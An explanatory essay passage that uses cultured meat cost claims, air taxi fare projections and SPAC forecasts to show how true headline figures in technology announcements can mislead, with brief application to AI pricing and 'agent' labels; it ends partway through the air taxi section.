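# What cost and deployment claims for cultured meat, air taxis and robotaxis teach about reading AI announcements

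## How can a true figure in a technology announcement mislead?

Companies developing a new technology tend to announce their progress in numbers. Makers of cultured meat, which grows from animal cells in tanks, published costs per pound. Developers of electric air taxis, small aircraft that take off and land vertically, published fares and launch dates. Companies building robotaxis, which carry passengers with no driver on board, published launch dates and safety comparisons. Enough time has passed to check many of these numbers against what happened. AI companies now publish similar numbers, such as the price of using a model or its score on a test, but many are too recent to check this way.

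The headline figure in an announcement, the number it leads with, can be accurate and still leave readers believing something untrue. US securities law calls such a statement a half-truth, one that is true but misleads by "omitting critical qualifying information". In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors had sued a fuel-storage company that had not told them about a coming limit on sulphur in ship fuel. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the rule they sued under covers half-truths but not pure omissions, where a company says nothing on a subject. CCH (2024), a legal publisher, summarised the court's example of a half-truth, in which a seller mentions that two new roads may run near a property but leaves out a third that might cut it in two. Similarly, a company that publishes no cost in an announcement has made no claim about cost, but if it does publish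 one, leaving out the conditions behind it can mislead readers.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression, and classes it as a form of deception. That label is often too strong for a technology announcement, since the person who wrote it may believe everything the number implies. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the writer believes it, and they have to correct for the misleading impression either way.

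### Six elements of a headline figure

A hypothetical announcement might read, "Our robot folds a shirt for four cents, a tenth of today's cost." A reader needs six pieces of information before using that number.

A true figure can mislead if the reader doesn't know what the company counted, which unit it used, and what it left out. Suppose a company says its machine folds shirts for four cents each. It may count a shirt as folded when the shirt leaves the machine, even if a worker then has to fold it again. The cost per laundry bag would look worse than the cost per shirt, because shirts are easy to fold and a real bag also holds fitted sheets. The reader also needs to know which costs and failures the company left out. Here the four cents cover electricity and spare parts, but not the machine or the person who watches it.

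Under the test conditions, staff laid each shirt flat by hand, and every shirt was cotton and the same size. A baseline is the earlier product, rival or human performance that a company compares itself with. Here it is a hotel employee who folds by hand for 40 cents, but in this invented example large laundries already own folding machines that do the job for 15 cents.

The remaining element is whether the company measured, modelled or promised the figure. A measured figure might come from reading the electricity meter while the robot folded a thousand shirts. A modelled figure is an estimate of what a shirt would cost in a factory that nobody has built, usually called a techno-economic analysis. A promised figure is a target, such as four cents by some future year. All three can look the same in an announcement, down to the number of decimal places.

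Promised figures need the most care. A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, is a listed shell that raises money and then merges with a private firm to bring it to the stock market. Firms that listed this way could talk about their future more freely than firms in an ordinary share offering. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, a study of mergers from 2004 to 2021, found that 80% of the firms gave projections, reaching four years ahead on average. Among those whose later revenue the researchers could observe, 35% met or beat their projections. These were mostly young, uncertain ventures, so the result is weak evidence about established companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026) says that projections can sound more certain than they are, especially to less sophisticated investors.

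### What a cost includes

Unit cost is cost divided by a chosen unit, such as a pound of meat, a passenger-mile or a shirt. It depends heavily on which costs are counted. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit when everything else is already in place, and the four cents in the invented announcement is close to that. Fully loaded cost adds the plant, labour, failures, supervision and earlier research.

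These figures can be far apart. Suppose the robot costs $50,000 and can fold 500,000 shirts before it wears out or becomes obsolete. One attendant, paid $20 an hour, watches four robots that each fold 50 shirts an hour. One shirt in four comes out badly, and a person refolds it for 40 cents. The company spent $10 million on research and hopes to spread that cost over 100 million shirts.

| Cents per shirt | Robots fully used | Robots half used |
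|---|---|---|
| Electricity and spare parts | 4 | 4 |
| Share of the robot's purchase price | 10 | 20 |
| Attendant | 10 | 10 |
| Refolding failures by hand | 10 | 10 |
| Share of earlier research | 10 | 20 |
| Fully loaded cost | 44 | 64 |

The four cents were correct, but the advertised saving of 90% has become a small loss compared with hand folding. Marginal cost is still the right number for a laundry that already owns an idle robot and is deciding whether to fold one more shirt. Someone deciding whether to buy the robot also needs to count the purchase price, the attendant and the failures. Whether to include research costs is more debatable. That money is already spent, so it need not affect today's price, but investors will want to know whether sales can ever repay it.

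The right-hand column depends on the difference between capacity, which is what a plant or fleet could produce if fully used, and output, which is what it does produce. Two hundred of these robots, each running 2,000 hours a year, have a capacity of 20 million shirts a year. The company can truthfully announce that capacity on the day it installs them, before any customer has sent in a shirt. A plant running below capacity spreads its fixed costs over fewer units, so a unit cost calculated at full capacity is too low for that plant.

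The price a buyer pays can also differ from what a product or service costs to provide. A company may set its price below cost to win customers, or well above cost if it has no rivals. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, a yearly review of his own forecasts, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) noted that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was still giving its rides away. Those rides clearly cost money to provide, but a falling price is easier to mistake for a falling cost, because a price list doesn't show whether a reduction comes from a discount or a real improvement in efficiency.

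A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one. AI models read and write in tokens, and companies usually charge for the models by the token. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, work through tasks of several steps and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight.

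### Three distortions

Unit-cost framing makes a product look cheaper by using a flattering unit or leaving out some costs. Suppose a company advertises printing at two cents a page. That figure is for a draft page with a few lines of text, and it includes the cost of the ink but not the printer.

People overlook the gap between demonstration and scale when they treat one success as routine performance. A demonstration takes place under conditions the developer chose. Deployment is routine use by paying or ordinary users, measured by output. Suppose a company films its robot making a perfect omelette and announces a robot chef. The film shows the eleventh attempt, in a kitchen where an engineer had set out every ingredient. A restaurant would need the robot to make two hundred omelettes a night with whatever ingredients the last shift left.

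Real demonstrations can be just as narrow. Brooks points out that humanoid robots dancing or somersaulting in videos do so on hard floors, after practising those moves for those exact surroundings. In a later essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that getting something to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than getting it to work for the first few dozen satisfied customers. This is his judgement from a long career in robotics, not a measurement. Software also spreads slowly, even though an extra copy costs nothing to manufacture. He reckons it typically takes 20 years or more, because businesses wait to see how others fare or do not want to change how they work. His example is the operating system Linux, which was started in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft adopted it only in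 2012.

A selective baseline makes a change look larger than it is. Suppose a carmaker announces that its new van uses 40% less fuel, but the comparison is with its own van from twelve years ago. The new van uses 3% less fuel than the van a rival sells today.

Every comparison needs a baseline, and a fair one depends on what the reader would otherwise do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study as one that compares how people perform a task with an AI system against a relevant baseline, such as the same task with internet access and no AI. Comparing the AI's users with people who had no help at all would give a bigger number, because it would credit the AI with whatever a search engine could have supplied.

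The three distortions often occur together. The invented shirt announcement contains all of them.

### A different product under the same name

A fourth pattern can occur alongside any of the others, and it affects forecasts more than costs. A company promises something hard, then sells an easier product under the original name. For example, a firm might promise a home robot that can cook any dish. Five years later it launches a "robot chef" that reheats the firm's own sealed meals, and the press reports that the robot chef has arrived.

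Brooks has followed changes of meaning like this for eight years. He writes that "flying car" once meant a vehicle that could both drive on roads and fly, and that it now means an electric aircraft that carries passengers between fixed landing places. He expects the meaning of "humanoid robot" to change in the same way. The companies that survive, he predicts, will "redefine what they are doing, without renaming it", and will sell machines with wheels for feet that people still call humanoid. His scorecard has a category for a promised technology that has not been delivered "but everyone thinks it has been". Brooks has a stake in the subject because his company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots that carry loads. His claim about humanoids is still a forecast, but the changes of meaning he records are easy to check against old announcements.

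Switching to an easier product is often good engineering, and the result may be useful to many people. But the switch makes it harder to judge whether the company kept its promise. Counting the easier product as success makes the forecast look accurate and its doubters look foolish, while counting only the original product can make a working service look like a failure. A fair judgment requires the original wording of the promise.

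Vague terms such as "AI agent" make the switch easier. Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers still disagree about what qualifies. In their definitions, OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that merely calls a calculator and one that pursues a goal over many steps may both be called agents. Writing about supply-chain planning software, the consultancy Gartner (2026) uses the term "agent washing" for the relabeling of conventional automation as agentic, and judges that vendors who claim full autonomy before 2027 are overstating what is possible.

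### Why announcements lean one way

There are several reasons to expect announcements to oversell a product more often than they undersell it, whereas random errors would do both about equally often. None of these reasons requires anyone to lie.

The most obvious reason to publish optimistic figures is money. *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (2021), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that buyers in SPAC mergers often value a private firm on its expected future, so a more aggressive projection raises the price the firm can ask. The SPAC's sponsors also have reason to be optimistic, because they need shareholders to approve the deal. In 142 such deals from 2010 to 2020, more than 90% of the target firms published at least one financial forecast, and the market at first responded well. Start-ups that raise money privately have a similar incentive but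 disclose less of their reasoning.

People who make wrong predictions have also tended to lose little by it. Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* (2026) recalls the venture capitalist John Doerr, who put $38 million into the Segway, a self-balancing scooter, and said that it might be bigger than the internet. Venture funds expect most of their investments to fail and a few to cover the losses, so one failed prediction does them little harm. In January 2024, however, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules that raised the expected liability for forward-looking statements in SPAC deals.

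Recruitment and competition also reward flattering figures. An engineer choosing between two employers may prefer the one that seems closer to success. When a rival announces a marginal cost, a company that publishes its fully loaded cost looks several times more expensive, even though its figure is more informative. Companies also choose when to announce. A team whose test went badly can wait for a better one, so published results would overrepresent good results even if every one were honest.

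Sincere belief probably matters as much as any of this. People who doubt that a technology will work seldom start companies to build it. Prospect suggests that the technologists who back a product often see themselves as improving society as well as making money, and Brooks thinks many people who make impossible promises really believe them. But Brooks also cites a *Wall Street Journal* story from December 2025 in which several heads of humanoid robot companies said publicly that the industry had oversold its machines.

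When journalists shorten a company's announcement, they may drop the test conditions behind a figure. The problem can also start in the press release itself. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 health-science press releases with the original journal articles and the resulting news stories. News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the press release had already done so. The study covered only health research, and because it was observational, it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. Still, it is a reason to read a company's own announcement, footnotes included, before blaming the newspaper.

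## How did cultured meat's reported cost fall so far while so little was sold?

Makers of cultured meat, which the industry prefers to call cultivated meat, have reported enormous cost reductions. Mosa Meat, a Dutch company, says its burgers now cost 99.999% less to make than the first cultured burger did in 2013. Upside Foods of California says it has cut its costs by 99.99% in under a decade. Yet when Upside launched a new chicken product in November 2026, its customers were eight restaurants and some university and company canteens. The reported costs fell so far partly because the comparisons start from hand-made prototypes, and partly because the product changed from nearly pure animal cells to a mixture of cells and plants.

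### How cells become meat

To make cultured meat, a producer takes living cells from an animal and grows them in a bioreactor, a tank that keeps them warm and supplies oxygen. The tank holds growth medium, a liquid containing sugars, amino acids and growth factors, which are proteins that prompt cells to divide. Early producers relied on fetal bovine serum, which comes from the blood of unborn calves. The serum is rich in growth factors but varies a lot (Posch 2026, *What Happened To The Cultivated Meat Revolution?*). Once enough cells have grown, workers separate them from the liquid and turn them into food.

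The cost of medium per kilogram of meat depends on the medium's price and on cell density, meaning how many cells each litre can hold. If a litre yields 30 grams of cells, a kilogram takes about 33 litres. At €10 a litre the medium alone would cost about €330, but at €0.20 a litre it would cost less than €7. *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) reports that the consultancy Arthur D Little thinks the price has fallen towards €0.20. Doubling the density would halve the medium cost again. Larger tanks can also lower the cost per kilogram, because a 20,000-litre tank does not need ten times the staff and pipework of a 2,000-litre one. But they are harder to stir and aerate without damaging the cells, and bacterial contamination ruins a bigger batch.

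### From a €250,000 burger to a $7.50 chicken breast

In August 2013 Mark Post, a professor of tissue engineering at Maastricht University, presented the first cultured beef burger in London. It cost about €250,000, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin funded it. The purpose was to prove that growing a burger was possible, not to make one cheaply, so almost any repeatable process would look thousands of times cheaper by comparison.

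In February 2021, the Israeli start-up Future Meat Technologies (2021) announced that it had cut the production cost of a cultured chicken breast to $7.50 per quarter-pound serving, which is $30 a pound or about $66 a kilogram. The serving was a blend of cultivated animal cells and plant ingredients, and the company did not give the share of cells. It also did not say whether it had measured the cost in a laboratory or modelled it. The figure came before production at its pilot plant, which the company expected to start later that year.

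In December 2021 the company reported a cost of $7.70 per pound, about three-quarters less than ten months earlier. The earlier figure was $7.50 for a quarter of a pound, so the change of unit made the company's progress look smaller than it was. The new figure was for a blend of cells and plant protein, so it was not the cost of a pound of cultured chicken cells.

The February announcement also said that Future Meat planned to sell to consumers and restaurants within 18 months, by August 2022. The company chose to publish that date even though it depended on regulators, whose speed it could not control. Asterisk's *Is Cultivated Meat For Real?* describes how companies in the industry repeatedly postponed their first sales. Future Meat renamed itself Believer Meats and in 2022 broke ground on a 200,000-square-foot factory in the United States. The FDA, America's food-safety regulator, told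 the company on July 24, 2025, almost three years after the planned launch, that it had no further questions about the safety of its chicken cells.

By December 2025 Believer had full US approval and a factory that had been open for only a few months. Green Queen's *Mosa Meat Raises $17.6M, Slashes Production Costs Ahead of Cultivated Beef Launch* describes it as the world's largest cultivated meat factory. Believer then closed, having been unable to raise new capital, according to AgFunderNews' *Mosa Meat raises $17.6m; prioritizes ‘fundamentals over speed’*. The factory shut before it could show whether $7.70 a pound held up in routine production, with the building and the staff included.

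Another company, California-based Eat Just, began selling cultured chicken in Singapore in December 2020 and acknowledged that it charged less than the chicken cost to make. Those sales proved that the product was legal and that people would eat it, but the menu price was no guide to the cost. In 2024 the company began selling a cheaper version in a Singapore shop, at S$7.20 for a 120-gram pack. Only 3% of it was cultured chicken, or less than four grams a pack.

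### Mosa Meat's 99.999%

In the month that Believer closed, Mosa Meat, which Post co-founded, announced that it had cut costs by 99.999% since the €250,000 burger. *Securing €15M and Cracking the Cost Code* calls this a "critical cost-parity milestone". The company did not publish the cost of a burger, but the reduction implies about €2.50. If the burger weighs 142 grams, as the 2013 one did, that is about €17.60 a kilogram, or €8 a pound. Friedrich (2026) does the same calculation in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* and also gets about €8 a pound.

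The result is less exact than it looks. Each additional nine in the percentage means a further tenfold reduction, and any cost between €1.25 and €3.75 would give a reduction that rounds to 99.999%. It is also unclear how many burgers the 2013 money bought. Mosa counts one for €250,000, while Green Queen counts two patties for the equivalent sum in dollars. If there were two, each cost €125,000, and a 100,000-fold reduction would bring that to €1.25.

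The larger problem is that the two burgers are different foods. The 2013 burger was mainly muscle cells. Today Mosa grows beef fat and mixes it with plant ingredients, and Green Queen cites this mix as a major reason for the lower cost. Mosa's chief executive, Maarten Bosch, told AgFunderNews that the company works with both fat and muscle cells. But the approval it is waiting for in the EU, Britain and Switzerland covers the fat cells.

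Mosa has not disclosed what share of the burger comes from cultivated cells, so the cost of the cultivated part can only be estimated as a range. Suppose, for illustration, that the share is 20% and that the plant ingredients cost €3 per kilogram. In a kilogram of burger costing €17.60, the plant part then costs €2.40. The remaining €15.20 pays for 200 grams of cultivated fat, or about €76 per kilogram. The table repeats the calculation for other shares and compares each result with the 2013 burger, which cost about €1.76 million per kilogram.

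| Cultivated share of burger | Cost per kg of the cultivated part | Reduction per kg since 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €18 | 99.999% |
| 50% | €32 | 99.998% |
| 20% | €76 | 99.996% |
| 10% | €149 | 99.992% |
| 5% | €295 | 99.983% |

The right-hand column barely changes, so Mosa's claim of a huge reduction holds under any plausible assumption about the blend. The middle column varies more than sixteenfold, and it is the one that matters for whether cultured beef can compete with conventional beef. The percentage reduction from a €250,000 prototype doesn't show whether it can, because even a product far too expensive to compete could be more than 99.9% cheaper than the prototype.

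A claim of "parity" also depends on which price is used for comparison. Bosch claimed that the burgers had reached a price point "ready for restaurant menus", which is more modest than matching supermarket mince. Bambridge-Sutton gives a beef price of €7.60 a kilogram in February 2026, less than half of Mosa's implied €17.60. Arthur D Little puts rough parity with conventional meat below €10 a kilogram. Post told AgFunderNews that costs must fall further before large-scale production makes sense. Mosa's largest tanks held 1,000 litres at the time, and it had sold nothing because it was still waiting for its first approval.

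### Upside Foods: a factory and two-litre bottles

Upside Foods, which began in 2015 as Memphis Meats, has published more figures than most of its rivals and received more scrutiny for them. In November 2021 it opened a plant in Emeryville, near San Francisco. Upside Foods (2021) announced that the plant could make "ground or whole cuts of meat, poultry, or seafood", producing more than 50,000 pounds of finished product a year, with a future capacity of more than 400,000 pounds.

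The mention of whole cuts was striking because they are harder to make. Cells floating freely in a tank produce a slurry suitable for nuggets and burgers, but for a fillet they have to grow together into sheets of tissue. Most companies had settled for the slurry, so being able to make fillets in volume would have put Upside well ahead when it asked investors for money.

Michigan Public (2023) carried a report in June that Upside's first product would be a textured chicken made from over 99% chicken cells. The report repeated the capacity figure of about 50,000 pounds a year. The first US customers ate the chicken on July 1, at Bar Crenn in San Francisco. Days later CBS News quoted Uma Valeti, Upside's founder and chief executive, as saying the company could produce 50,000 to 75,000 pounds a year "right away".

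That September WIRED reported that Upside was growing the Bar Crenn chicken in two-litre plastic roller bottles. Technicians coated each bottle with pig gelatin, added cells and medium, and left it turning in a heated cabinet for about a week. They then scraped out a thin layer of tissue by hand and pressed many layers together. A current employee estimated that each bottle yielded two to three grams. An average chicken breast weighs about 170 grams, so one breast would take 57 to 85 bottles. Making 50,000 pounds a year this way would take roughly 8 to 11 million bottles.

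The restaurant was serving one-ounce portions to 16 diners a month, or one pound of chicken, while Upside's stated capacity came to more than 4,000 pounds a month. Guides showed visitors the plant's large steel tanks, but former and current employees said that the 500-litre tanks for growing tissue rarely produced usable sheets and that contamination often ruined a batch.

The evidence for the bottles is stronger than the evidence for the failed tanks. Upside's chief operating officer, Amy Chen, had confirmed the bottles to a trade publication in June. The accounts of failed tanks came from mostly anonymous sources, though several of them described the same problems. Chen replied that the article contained factual inaccuracies but did not address the specific points. She added that Upside did not intend to scale up the fillet process "in its current form". The company also objected to calling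 the scraping tool a "squeegee" and said it was a custom-made spatula.

Upside gave a more substantial answer a few months later, after *MIT Technology Review* listed lab-grown meat among the worst technology failures of 2023, with Upside's fillet as its example. French (2024), in *Lab-grown meat makes MIT's list of top technology failures*, reported Valeti's reply that the company had repeatedly shown it could scale up its other process, which uses free-floating cells for minced and blended products. That was a fair description of its plans, but it did not support the earlier claims about whole cuts. Upside also couldn't yet sell anything from the other process, because the FDA had confirmed to WIRED that its review covered only cells harvested as thin sheets. In mid-2023, therefore, Upside had clearance only for a product it couldn't make in volume.

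One former senior employee denied that the company was lying, telling WIRED that it shared milestones to keep people believing in the industry. The milestones were often accurate in a narrow sense. In December 2021 Upside announced a growth medium free of animal ingredients, but the chicken at Bar Crenn was still made with pig gelatin and, according to an employee, cattle serum.

### From 2,000 to 20,000 litres

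Upside then did much of what Valeti had said it would do. It had announced a large factory in Illinois in September 2023, but it postponed that project and chose to expand its Emeryville plant first, according to Upside Foods' *The Winding Road from First Sale to Commercial Scale* (2024). By then it had completed dozens of runs in 2,000-litre tanks. The Bar Crenn dinners ended, and the fillet was served only at tasting events.

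The new product, Upside Chicken, went on sale in November 2026. It blends cultivated chicken with soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil. Ataman (2026), in *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*, reports that the company's 20,000-litre tanks can produce more than a million pounds of it a year. Restaurants and canteens pay about as much for it as for premium organic chicken. Dishes start at $12, according to VegNews' *You Can Now Order $19 Lab-Grown Korean Fried Chicken Starting This Week*. Bar Crenn had charged $150 for a six-course dinner that included an ounce of the fillet.

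Upside also announced a 10,000-fold increase without giving the baseline, and reports describe it differently. FoodBev Media's *Upside Foods launches cultivated chicken as production scales* calls it an increase in production capacity, while Fox (2026), in *Cultivated chicken moves closer to mass production*, calls it an increase in "cultivation scale". Jendrischik (2026), in *Upside Foods*, quotes Valeti as counting from the company's beginnings. If the figure refers to tank size, a 20,000-litre tank implies a starting point of two litres. If it refers to annual capacity, the starting point is 100 pounds a year. Either is plausible for a start-up's first experiments, but the increase looks very different against other baselines in Upside's own earlier announcements.

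| Baseline | Size | Increase by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel implied by the 10,000-fold claim | 2 litres | 10,000 times |
| Tissue tanks in the 2021 plant | 500 litres | 40 times |
| Tanks in use by February 2024 | 2,000 litres | 10 times |
| Capacity announced in 2021 | 50,000 lb a year | 20 times |
| Future capacity announced in 2021 | 400,000 lb a year | 2.5 times |

The tenfold step since 2024 is probably the most informative for a forecaster, because tanks get harder to run as they grow and Upside took that step with a process it was preparing to sell.

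The million pounds is finished product, only part of which is cultivated chicken. According to Jendrischik, Valeti told interviewers that cultivated chicken is the largest ingredient after water and makes up a double-digit percentage, without giving the number. The share must therefore be at least 10%, and it must be below 50% because there is more water than chicken. A million pounds of Upside Chicken would then contain between 100,000 and 500,000 pounds of cultivated cells. The 2021 capacity was 50,000 pounds. If that meant meat like the 2023 fillet, which was nearly all cells, the capacity to grow chicken cells has risen between two and ten times, rather than twenty.

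Fox notes that Upside's figures describe what the plant could produce and that nobody has verified how much it does produce. If each of the eight restaurants used 50 pounds a week, together they would need about 21,000 pounds a year, or 2% of the announced capacity. The canteens would add an unknown amount. Even at full capacity, the plant would produce very little compared with the ordinary chicken industry. Americans eat roughly eight billion chickens a year, and just one pound of meat from each would be 8,000 times the plant's annual capacity.

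The price of premium organic chicken is also easier to match than that of ordinary chicken. Valeti expects to match ordinary chicken only with tanks of 50,000 to 100,000 litres, which Upside has not built. The company has not said what the product costs to make, and a start-up about to raise money has good reasons to accept a loss on early sales. The launch is still much stronger evidence than a cost per pound in a press release, because several kitchens now buy the product at a price that customers will pay, which was not true of the fillet.

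### What the engineers' models assumed

Companies usually publish cost figures without showing how they calculated them. Techno-economic analyses, which are engineers' estimates for unbuilt plants, do state their assumptions. Three of them have shaped much of the debate about cultured meat, and their estimates differ widely.

In *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (2021), the independent process engineer David Humbird estimated that a kilogram of wet cells would cost about $37 if grown in 20,000-litre tanks with nutrients added during the run, and about $51 in smaller tanks that constantly replace their medium. Animal cells grow slowly, are harmed by their own waste and break when the liquid moves too violently, which limits tank size and cell density. The plant also has to be extremely clean, because bacteria multiply much faster than animal cells. Humbird concluded that the cost would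 probably keep cultured meat from becoming affordable food.

In the same year, the Dutch consultancy CE Delft estimated that cultured meat could cost about $6.40 a kilogram by 2030. The Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, commissioned the work. The estimate assumes a plant making 10,000 tonnes a year, far cheaper growth factors, food-grade ingredients instead of pharmaceutical ones, and investors who wait longer for their money. It is better read as the cost under those conditions than as a forecast that they will be met.

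Pasitka and colleagues published the third analysis in *Nature Food* in 2024. They grew chicken cells continuously at up to 130 million cells per millilitre, several times the density producers usually reach, in an animal-free medium that cost $0.63 a litre. From those measurements they estimated that a plant with 50,000 litres of tank volume could make cultivated chicken for $6.20 a pound, or nearly $14 a kilogram. They measured the density and the medium cost but only modelled the factory. Future Meat, the company founded by co-author Yaakov Nahmias, might have tested the model, but it closed the following year.

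| Analysis | Estimated cost per kg | What the estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Humbird (2021) | $37 or $51 | Limits on tank size and density; very clean plants |
| CE Delft (2021) | about $6.40 | Cheap growth factors, food-grade inputs and patient investors by 2030 |
| Pasitka and colleagues (2024) | about $14 | Laboratory density and medium cost carrying over to a full plant |

These estimates are closer to a fully loaded cost than most company figures because they include the plant as well as the ingredients. Some of Humbird's assumptions may already be out of date, because growth medium has become cheaper since he wrote. For example, when Upside Foods announced its minced products, it reported that it had developed cells that grow without the growth factor that had been the most expensive in its process.

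It is hard to tell whether the 2026 launch refutes Humbird, because the product is a blend. At his $37 a kilogram for cells, a mixture of 20% cells and 80% other ingredients at $3 a kilogram would cost about $9.80 a kilogram before processing, packaging and transport. A company could therefore sell the blend at the price of premium chicken even if Humbird were right about the cells. Upside's new tanks show that a company can produce cultured meat at a scale Humbird had allowed for, since they are about the size of the larger tanks in his model. The tanks of 50,000 litres or more that Valeti wants for matching ordinary chicken would exceed that size.

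### Did the money run out, or did the science fall short?

Bruce Friedrich, who founded the Good Food Institute, argues that the industry's troubles came from capital and regulation, and that the science has held up well. He cites state bans on cultured meat, approvals that took years, and a shortage of money to build factories. He says the resulting gloom among investors forced companies to cut their research. He also writes that one pessimistic assumption after another has turned out to be wrong.

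There is good evidence for part of this. Investment in cultured meat companies fell to $139 million in 2024 and to $36 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Green Queen. Believer had regulatory approval and a factory but closed for lack of capital. Regulation also seems to have delayed Upside. In February 2024 Upside said its new products were already under regulatory review, and it launched them in November 2026, though it may have spent some of that time expanding its plant.

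Upside's earlier history fits the argument less well. The company had raised more than $600 million, over a fifth of all the money that had gone into the industry by the end of 2022, and had the first US clearance, but it still couldn't make fillets in its large tanks. Posch also blames public perception more than any fundamental engineering problem, and points to Florida's ban, but describes whole muscle tissue as hard to reproduce, for much the same reasons that doctors still can't routinely grow replacement organs. State bans can't explain why sales stayed so small in California, where the product was legal.

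The shortage of money is hard to interpret. Investors may have left because interest rates rose or fashions changed, or because they judged that the cost of a pound of cultured chicken would not fall far enough. In the second case, the shortage partly reflects doubts about the technology, but outsiders can't tell the two cases apart. Friedrich writes that if cultured meat never reaches the price of conventional meat, the reason will be a failure of execution, not impossible science. By that reasoning, no commercial failure could count against his view of the science.

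Some of his supporting figures are also less complete than they seem. Wildtype, a company that makes cultured salmon, has input costs under $10 a pound, but inputs do not include the plant or the staff. Zak Weston of Food System Innovations, another organisation that supports the industry, has reviewed cost models from five companies. He says the companies could match or beat conventional meat with their current cells and medium "if produced in commercial-scale facilities". That may be correct, and Weston has seen details that outsiders have not. But the models are private, and people disagree about whether cultured meat can be produced at that scale.

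People in the industry also disagree about whether costs must fall before companies scale up. Wildtype's co-founder, Justin Kolbeck, told Friedrich that his company already has the science and the recipe and lacks only volume. Post told AgFunderNews that companies must reach their cost targets "before scaling, not after". If Kolbeck is right, investors are holding back a product that would become cheap once they paid for a factory. But a factory built too early would only produce expensive meat in larger quantities if Post is right. The best test would be a plant with tanks of 50,000 litres or more whose operator published its output and full cost. Upside is seeking money for a larger factory but has not promised to publish either figure.

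In June 2026, Harvey (2026) reported in *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats* that Upside had confirmed its interest in buying Believer's plant. Bankrupt companies' buildings often sell for much less than they cost to build, and a lower purchase price would reduce Upside's cost per pound. That figure would be correct for Upside, but anyone using it to predict costs at the next factory would need to add back the money that Believer's investors lost.

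## Why did air taxi fares look cheap on paper?

Air taxi fares looked cheap because developers assumed that each aircraft would make dozens of trips a day with most of its seats filled. It was also easy to compare the fare for one air taxi seat with the fare for a whole car. By December 2026, ten years after Uber published its first fare estimates, no company was known to be selling air taxi rides to the general public, so nobody had tested the promised fares.

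### Batteries, pilots and certification

An electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft, or eVTOL, rises like a helicopter but has several electric motors and propellers spread across its frame. Some models, such as those of the Chinese company EHang, have propellers that always point upwards. The Californian companies Joby and Archer use propellers that tilt forward after take-off, so that wings hold the aircraft up while it cruises, which takes less energy. Electric motors are also simpler and more efficient than a helicopter's engine. Live Science's *The first flying taxis could start operating in 2026* (2026) reports that NASA thinks this could make the aircraft cheaper to build and run.

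Other costs reduce that saving. Taking off and landing vertically drains a battery very quickly, which wears it out. The aerospace analyst Bill Sweetman told Live Science that filings by Beta Technologies, a Vermont developer, suggested it would have to replace its aircraft's batteries every year. Pilots also cost more per passenger, because Joby's and Archer's aircraft carry four passengers while an airliner carries a hundred or more.

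A developer also needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of the aircraft's design, before it can run an ordinary commercial service. Sergio Cecutta, a consultant who follows the industry, expects this to take around 1,000 hours of test flights overseen by regulators. He said even the most advanced developers had flown only a few hundred hours, usually spread over several designs. During this testing, the company has to pay its engineers without any income from fares.

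### The fares that developers published

Uber's 2016 Elevate paper estimated that a flight from San Francisco to San Jose would take 15 minutes, compared with nearly two hours by car. It put the fare at $129 at first and $20 in the long run. Uber expected to start the service in 2023, according to *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), an annual review by the aviation trade publication AIN. Joby bought Uber's air taxi division in 2021 and aimed to start in 2024.

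Joby, Archer and the German company Lilium all went public in 2021 by merging with SPACs, listed shell companies that let young firms publish ambitious projections. That November, AIN collected the developers' figures and asked how they had arrived at them. A passenger-mile is one passenger carried one mile, and a seat-mile is one seat carried one mile, occupied or not.

| Company | Figure published in 2021 | Stated basis |
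|---|---|---|
| Lilium | $2.25 per passenger-mile in 2026 | 4.5 of 6 seats filled, 25 flights a day of 60 miles |
| Joby | Fare of $3.00 per mile in 2026 | 2.3 passengers, 40 flights a day of 24 miles |
| Archer | Fare of $3.30 per seat-mile | Not published in detail |
| Vertical Aerospace (UK) | Cost of $1 per passenger-mile | About a fifth of a helicopter's operating cost |

Joby's plan implied that each aircraft would bring in about $2.4 million a year if it flew every day. The company expected to earn $1.73 per seat-mile, and an aircraft with four passenger seats making 40 flights of 24 miles a day would produce 3,840 seat-miles, or about $6,600 in revenue.

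### How busy does the aircraft have to be?

Lilium assumed that each aircraft would make 25 flights a day of 60 miles each, with 4.5 passengers per flight, which comes to 6,750 passenger-miles a day. At Lilium's figure of $2.25 per passenger-mile, the aircraft would cost about $15,190 a day to run.

If the aircraft made only 12 flights a day with three passengers on each, some costs, such as electricity, would fall, but others, such as the aircraft lease, would stay the same. Lilium's split between fixed and variable costs is not public, so this example assumes that 60% of the daily cost is fixed. The fixed part is then about $9,110 a day, and the remaining $6,080 comes to $243 for each of the 25 flights. Twelve flights would add $2,920 to the fixed part, for a total of about $12,030. Spread over only 2,160 passenger-miles, that is $5.57 per passenger-mile.

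| Flights a day | Passengers per flight | Cost per passenger-mile |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.5 | $2.25 |
| 25 | 3 | $3.38 |
| 12 | 4.5 | $3.71 |
| 12 | 3 | $5.57 |

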